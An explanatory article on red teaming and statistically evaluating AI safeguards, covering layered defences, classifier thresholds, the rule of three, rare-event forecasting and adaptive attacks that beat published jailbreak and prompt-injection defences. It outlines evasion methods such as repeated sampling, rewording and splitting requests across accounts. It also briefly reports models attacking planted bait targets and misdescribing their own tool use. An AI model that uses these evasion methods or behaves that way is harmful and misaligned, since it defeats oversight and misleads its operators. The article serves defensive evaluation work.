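# Stress-testing AI safeguards before release: what it reveals and what it misses

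## What is tested and what counts as a failure

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as training that makes a chatbot decline certain requests. Others are outside it, such as programs that screen questions and answers, rules about who may use which features, or a person who must approve an action before the system takes it. Stress-testing means attacking these measures under conditions harder than ordinary use to find out where they fail. When people or programs play the adversary, this is usually called red teaming. Developers do much of this testing before they release a model, partly with outside testers, and publish the results in a report called a system card.

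The practice descends from penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's computers with the client's permission. The work closely resembles a real attack, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, observes that only context and authorisation separate the two. Dijkstra (1970) described the main limit of such testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*. He calculated that trying every possible input to one multiplying circuit would take more than 10,000 years, and concluded that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

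### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model that September, gives a fairly full account of the safeguards that apply when someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen.

OpenAI first checks the user's account. It gives vetted researchers wider access to sensitive help in biology and cybersecurity, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as high-risk. This check fails when an attacker takes over a vetted account or when the system treats a legitimate researcher as a threat. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool".

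The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI model that reads requests or answers and blocks any it rates as harmful. In OpenAI's two-tier system, a fast classifier sorts messages by topic and passes any about biology or cybersecurity to a slower, more thorough monitor. If the fast classifier does not label a disguised request as biology, the request may never reach the monitor.

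OpenAI has also trained the model itself to decline such requests. This safeguard fails when the model answers them. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Further checks run while the model writes. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors patterns in the model's internal activity. If they suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears or blocks it. Classifiers that read only the answer can miss harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could obtain answers that looked innocent alone and whose meaning was clear only when read with the question. The Anthropic team replaced its input classifier with one that reads the question and answer together.

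In the last layer, automated systems and sometimes people later review suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can then restrict or ban. An attacker can defeat this review by splitting a project into steps that each look permissible and spreading them over several sessions or accounts, so that no reviewer sees the whole project. Even when review catches an attacker, the model has already given its first answers.

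Whether a failure at one layer counts as a failure of the system depends on the task and on whether the layers fail independently. OpenAI argues that a single failure matters less for biological weapons, since an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That seems reasonable for a long laboratory project, but less so for a task where one good answer is enough. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both, but the figure stays close to 10% if the same disguise fools both. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

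### When the system can act

An AI agent is a model that takes actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Refusals and classifiers still apply to an agent, but permission checks and human approvals limit its actions more directly. Anthropic built its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated workspace where the agent can do little damage, but somebody has to configure it for each new task.

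Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably routine, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. In Anthropic's test, as Hyrax reports it, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When a user approves a dangerous command, the failure is easy to overlook afterwards because the command is recorded as approved by a human.

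OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated office work designed to invite mistakes such as data leaks and unauthorised payments. The policy cut the rate of these mistakes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. But the safeguard works only if the model asks, so it can fail before any human sees a prompt.

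### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

Those office simulations had no attacker, so they were a different sort of test from a jailbreak attempt. Developers' reports mix results about what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how it behaves when nobody attacks it, and readers can easily confuse them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both a capability test and a safeguard test. The capability test, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, which indicates how much harm its safeguards have to prevent. The safeguard test used a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

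For the behaviour result, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target as bait in the surrounding test system, which the model had no legitimate reason to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

None of these numbers can replace another. A model that leaves the bait alone may still write an attack program for a user with a clever prompt. A low capability score may only mean that the safeguards were on. For example, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved building proof-of-concept attacks when it had standard safeguards, and 92% with the wider access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

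Results also depend on which safeguards were running. OpenAI obtained the 91.5% figure by attacking the model without the classifiers that protect it in the product, so an ordinary user faces more obstacles than the figure reflects. The bait test also ran without active cyber safeguards. It used two planted targets, and OpenAI says a clean result on it is limited evidence about other tasks.

### Where to set the threshold

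A classifier typically gives each request a harmfulness score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. Any threshold will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives.

Take an invented classifier that scores requests from 0 to 1, and give it 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Block above 0.9 | Block above 0.5 |
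|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 90% | 33% |

The stricter setting catches 90 more harmful requests and blocks 1,900 more harmless ones, about 21 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed request could lead to and how rare harmful requests are. If the same 100,000 harmless requests came with only ten harmful ones, the stricter setting would catch about one more harmful request than the lenient setting and still block 1,900 more harmless ones.

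Real systems show the same pattern. Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage classifier, in which the second stage re-examines what the first has flagged. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of overeager actions, where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%, though the 17% is based on just 52 examples. The second stage can clear actions that the first flagged but cannot catch those it missed, so adding it cannot reduce misses.

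SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a similar trade-off between two generations of OpenAI's models. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. With the numbers in the table, going from Sol's rates to Astra's would cut missed harms from 338 to 171 but raise false positives from 1,000 to 4,700. The model changed along with its safeguards, so this isn't purely a change of threshold, but the effect on users would be the same.

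A report that gives only one of the two error rates is therefore of little use, since a classifier that blocked everything would miss nothing. Cunningham and colleagues address this by setting the thresholds of competing classifiers so that each refuses 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then comparing how well the classifiers resist attack. Better design can also reduce both error rates at once. Their final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second check that uses more compute, and it refuses 0.05% of all traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of those requests presumably should have been refused, so the true false-positive rate should be even lower.

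### The safety margin

Developers sometimes choose a strict threshold knowing that most of the additional requests it blocks will be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these deliberately blocked, probably benign requests a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin is meant to catch dangerous requests that the classifier misjudges as slightly less dangerous than they are.

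For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They also aim to block high-risk "dual-use" work, such as penetration testing, which serves both defenders and attackers, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking. Most of the margin lies in low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign work, such as debugging, should pass, though some of it also falls inside the margin.

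Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin in biology, blocking almost all biology questions and sending them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, introduced in August, cut these diversions by about 85%. The company defends the original setting on the grounds that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

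If a jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin, the safeguard has failed but the attacker has gained little, and Anthropic classes the jailbreak as minor. It classed the bypass that preceded Fable 5's June 2026 suspension this way. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves a good deal to judgement, because the same company sets the margin and decides how far into it an attacker has got.

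### Terms for describing an attack

Outsiders can check such judgements more easily when a test comes with a threat model, which states who might attack or misuse the system and with what skill, access and aim. One example is a novice with an ordinary account who wants to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI plans separately for that novice and for an expert pursuing a new pathogen, and safeguards that stop the novice may do little against the expert. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model also covers the model acting harmfully on its own, without a malicious user.

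A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a saved list of prompts that a developer runs on each new model. An adaptive attack changes in response to the safeguard, as when a tester reads a refusal, rewords the request and tries again. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results need careful interpretation. OpenAI's static prompts came from automated attackers instructed to beat its earlier models, so OpenAI notes that low scores for older models are to be expected. On the high-risk biology set, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the prompts and Astra resisted 97.3%. The 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks also comes from a static test. OpenAI tests adaptive attackers separately, and counts a defence as successful only if the model withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

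Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, such as analysing a single software flaw. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker can ask nearly anything in the field. The threshold for "universal" can vary even within one paper. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions in a domain, but their main result is that no attack on the final system got detailed enough answers to all eight of their questions. One attack got answers to more than five, which is a majority, so it could count as universal under their definition.

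Attack success rate is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean the share of attempts that get past the safeguard or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt does. If a test makes ten attempts at each of 20 forbidden tasks and six succeed, all on different tasks, the rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per task. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks in its internal test, counted per query. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, which allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the counting method does not explain the whole gap, but an attacker who can try again cares mainly about the success rate over repeated attempts.

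## What a run of clean tests proves: the statistics

Developers also report tests in which no attack succeeds, and it is easy to read too much into these results. A clean run only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. It holds on one request with probability 1 − p, and on n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

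If a safeguard fails independently with probability p on each request, the chance that a test of n requests exposes at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 requests on average, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 63% chance of exposing at least one failure and a 37% chance of exposing none.

The upper bound on the failure rate p is the highest value at which a run of n trials without a failure is still plausible. Statisticians usually set the threshold at a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. A single failure in the run would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

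The last column applies the bound to a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. But rates well below the bound can still matter. A safeguard that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass a 10,000-request test about 90% of the time, and would then fail about 100 times a day in a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

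Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a clean result of this kind. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could deliberately do something very rarely, since rare misbehaviour is hard to catch. It told Mythos 5.1 to take a certain action 1% of the time. In each of three settings where the model had to supply its own randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. A 1% rate would have produced about 40 actions, so the test clearly rules out that rate, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000. In other settings the model did act, though less often than instructed, and Anthropic notes that such behaviour is "harder for a fixed-size evaluation to detect".

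### When trials are not independent

Safety tests often make many attempts at a small number of scenarios. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With detectors for injected instructions switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in any given scenario, and would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40. It succeeded in only 18, some of them many times, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 22.

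This clustering also weakens clean results. In a web-browsing test, Anthropic made ten attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 110 environments. With its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.27%. If the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, the test is more like 110 trials, and the bound is 2.7%. The right figure is probably between the two.

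Failures can also cluster after release. Once a jailbreak circulates, thousands of people may use it on the same day, so a daily average of failures might come from months with few or none followed by a sudden surge.

### When tests do not resemble real use

A bound from testing applies only to requests like those tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on how people use it, so testers can predict its failure rate in service only if their test cases are statistically representative of that use.

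Many AI safety tests are deliberately unrepresentative of real use. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 sessions, in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The scenarios came from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 descriptions. This lets Anthropic concentrate on dangerous situations, but the company cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A failure rate from such an audit could be higher than in real use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour, or lower, because real users do things the list doesn't cover.

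One remedy is to test on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They used these counts to forecast the rates after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

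The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Even tests that use real requests can therefore give a misleading rate if the software around the model differs from that of the live system.

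Sample size also limits what realistic sampling can detect. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### When an attacker looks for the worst request

The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the requests that testers sampled, while an attacker looks for the request most likely to work. If exactly one of a million ways of phrasing a harmful question always gets an answer, a tester who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it succeeds every time and can share it with others.

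Rewording a harmful query can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, even when no one is trying to get around the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries. For one hateful query, the estimated chance that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A test that used only the original wording would have given almost no warning of that risk.

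A better attacker can change the result just as much. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attacker's success rate on the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.05% to 12.80% of attempts, and it broke 36 scenarios, up from 18. A clean run against one attacker therefore puts no firm bound on how often another could succeed.

### Trying the same request again

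An attacker may also succeed by repeating the same request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who sends the query 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

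In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues used repetition systematically in Best-of-N jailbreaking, which keeps trying varied versions of a request until one works. As Jones and colleagues summarise the finding, the share of test requests that get through grows predictably with the number of attempts.

More recently, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries, without a jailbreak, to five small open models. They first collected one answer per query, generated by always taking the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per query with ordinary randomness.

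| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries, so testing a single answer can miss differences between models.

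The rise probably overstates the danger somewhat. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe queries would have at least one answer flagged as harmful after 10,000 tries. The models also ran without outside safeguards. On a commercial service, someone who sends the same forbidden request thousands of times is likely to attract attention.

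A few extra attempts can help an attacker even against a strong commercial model. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, an attacker had a 0.4% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with fifteen. The last two figures are slightly below the roughly 3.9% and 5.8% expected if attempts were independent. For Fable 5.1, the chance rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 1.0% with fifteen.

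### The older argument from aircraft software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini report that a common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

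In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With ten copies they would wait about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Even then, they would have only one failure from which to estimate a rate.

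Fixing faults found during testing does not help enough, because frequent faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that higher average. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply carry over their confidence from before the fix. AI developers face the same difficulty whenever they retrain a model.

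Engineers had hoped to get around the problem by writing a program several times, letting the versions vote, and multiplying their small failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli objected that this works only if the versions fail independently, and that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Multiplying the failure probabilities of layered AI safeguards requires the same independence.

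AI developers have the advantage of being able to run many copies of a model at once. In the earlier example, bounding failures at one a day takes thirty million test requests, which is only three days of that service's traffic. Checking the answers is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the developer would have to sort through 3,000 false alarms to find about three real failures.

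According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding applications, but also says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own audit. Before publishing the system card, it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asked it to review the alignment chapter. According to the review, the chapter's list of blind spots left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. In section 6.1.3 of the card, Anthropic replied that the internal discussion had mainly concerned behaviours so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". It called this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations,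 rather than a temporary blind spot".

The arithmetic supports Anthropic. Even if all 4,100 sessions had been independent, representative and clean, they could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400 with 95% confidence. Behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have had only a 4% chance of appearing. Well-chosen scenarios can improve those odds, but only for behaviours the testers know how to provoke.

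### What prior knowledge can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. The tester starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. If the tester claims no prior knowledge and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean trials there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 3/n, the same bound that the rule of three gives.

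Williams and colleagues used a different mild prior when they compared rates. They added half a failure to every count, so zero failures in 100,000 replies became about 1 in 200,000. This avoids treating an unseen failure as impossible, but it adds no information about the model.

Evidence from an earlier model can lower the bound much further. Suppose the previous model handled a million similar requests without a failure. If the new model is known to be at least as safe, its own 10,000 clean trials bring the total to 1,010,000, and the bound falls from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in a million. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumption that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, which the new trials can barely test.

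In another invented case, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard never fails and a 50% chance that it fails once in 100,000 requests. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability that it never fails rises only to about 52.5%. If the alternative were one failure in 1,000 requests, the same trials would nearly rule out that alternative. Testing can settle a disagreement about common failures, but conclusions about very rare ones depend mostly on what people believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence seems to let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, though not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

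### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to get more out of a test in which nothing goes wrong. Counting only failures throws away information. A model may refuse two requests even though one had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding and the other one in a thousand. The second is much closer to failure, and a developer can use such near misses to estimate what a larger number of requests would produce. The method has five steps:

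1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query. Repeated sampling is expensive, so in most of their experiments the team calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values: a probability of 0.000001 becomes −2.6, 0.01 becomes −1.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.4.
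3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. Extend the line to the size of the planned deployment. Among n queries, the worst should have a score that about one query in n reaches, so set S = 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Turn the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

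Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth worst has one in a million. If the developer ran each query once, the test would almost certainly be clean. But extending a line through those two points gives an elicitation probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

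The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as the highest flood in a century. The largest values drawn from many different distributions tend toward one of three general patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a straight line at the extreme end. Jones and colleagues justified this choice by a loose analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main support for it is how well it fits the data.

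They used the fitted line to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above some danger level, and the chance of at least one harmful output across the whole deployment. The last forecast uses the formula from the start of this section, with a different p for each query. This chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

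For misuse, the team generated up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

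Jones and colleagues call these forecasts high-quality, which seems generous. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning, but a low forecast would be weak grounds for reassurance.

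Results were better in two other experiments. In one of them, a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled real answers and checked them for useful instructions, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. Checking real answers comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, although the team left out topics where a query already succeeded at least half the time.

The other experiment tested for misaligned choices with no attacker involved. The team wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for an AI assistant, then asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. On questions where no instructions in the test sample made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. But a model's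 multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Where the forecasts should fail

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. New uses and adaptive attacks break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues tested neither. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million requests a day is a ten-thousandfold increase. They expect the line to continue, but it is fitted to only ten points, and a small change in its slope makes a large difference to a forecast that far out.

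The line can also miss a failure that produces no near misses in the test, because the forecast relies on them. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it sees one unusual phrase. Queries without the phrase might all have elicitation probabilities near zero, with no sign of the exception. Littlewood and Strigini warned about this in ordinary software, where failures often come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

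### Newer ways to measure rare behaviour

Much of the work since then tries to measure small probabilities with less computation. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods for studying rare events in other random systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for individual events, which could replace the rough ones in the first step of Jones's method.

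Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that gives such answers more often, then sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates the original model's failure rate. The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

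They then used these estimates to predict the worst cases among held-back queries, and the predictions matched well. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The held-back set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and the team split the rewordings at random, so many held-back queries were rewordings of ones in the test set.

Other researchers have tried to make the models themselves easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents so that Jones's method, applied to a small set of tasks, better predicts their worst case on a much larger set.

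Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most outside testers of commercial models don't have that access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that works without access to the weights. It estimates how likely prompts are to produce a given behaviour and identifies the kinds of prompt that lead to the most severe results.

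## Controlled attacks on safeguards

Jones and colleagues' forecasts leave out attackers who adapt to a safeguard. To measure how much difference such attackers make, researchers test a safeguard whose design they know against different attackers, keeping the tasks and the definition of success the same.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

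They blame the gap on how designers usually test. Many replay a fixed list of prompts that worked on an earlier model. Others run a general-purpose attack program, but give it little computing time and don't adjust it to the defence they are testing.

### How an adaptive attack works

All the attacks in the experiment follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how close each one came to the goal, keeps the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. A graded score lets the attacker recognise a near miss and build on it. If it learns only whether it succeeded, it is close to guessing at random until its first success.

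Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how they come up with new inputs:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which small changes to the text would make a forbidden answer more likely. They are still unreliable on language models, and the team used one against only a single defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to be the attacker, strengthening whatever habits earned high scores. The attacker had 32 sessions of five tries on each task.
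- Search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model write variations on the better ones, much as a breeder would. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- Human attackers used their own ingenuity. More than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Some of the automated attackers had access to information an ordinary user would not have, such as the confidence score of a filter they were attacking. The contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was running.

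### Results for the twelve defences

The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings and encounters planted instructions. The table shows the share of 80 scenarios in which the planted instruction worked, for seven of those defences on two commercial models. "Static" is AgentDojo's fixed attack and "search" is the adaptive attack.

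| Defence | Type | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
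| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence. A new defence tested on this model with this attack would therefore have got a perfect score even if it did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded against the same undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

Prompting defences add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, while adaptive attacks had rates above 95%. The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's effect, because the developers of the model tested had already trained it to resist injected instructions, and static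 attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against static attacks.

The team concludes that prompting defences add no robustness. This seems right for three of the four models they tried, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would overcome that too. The contest partly supports this, since people beat every challenge, including those on GPT-5 Mini, where fewer than 1.5% of submissions worked. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past RPO, a third prompting defence meant to stop jailbreaks, 98% of the time.

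Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. Researchers in image recognition had already found years earlier that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack generated.

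Among the filters, PIGuard held up best on Gemini, letting 71% of attacks through. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it, so at least part of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking a lot of content indiscriminately. With PromptGuard on, the agent completed 72% of its ordinary tasks, but 94% of attacks got through.

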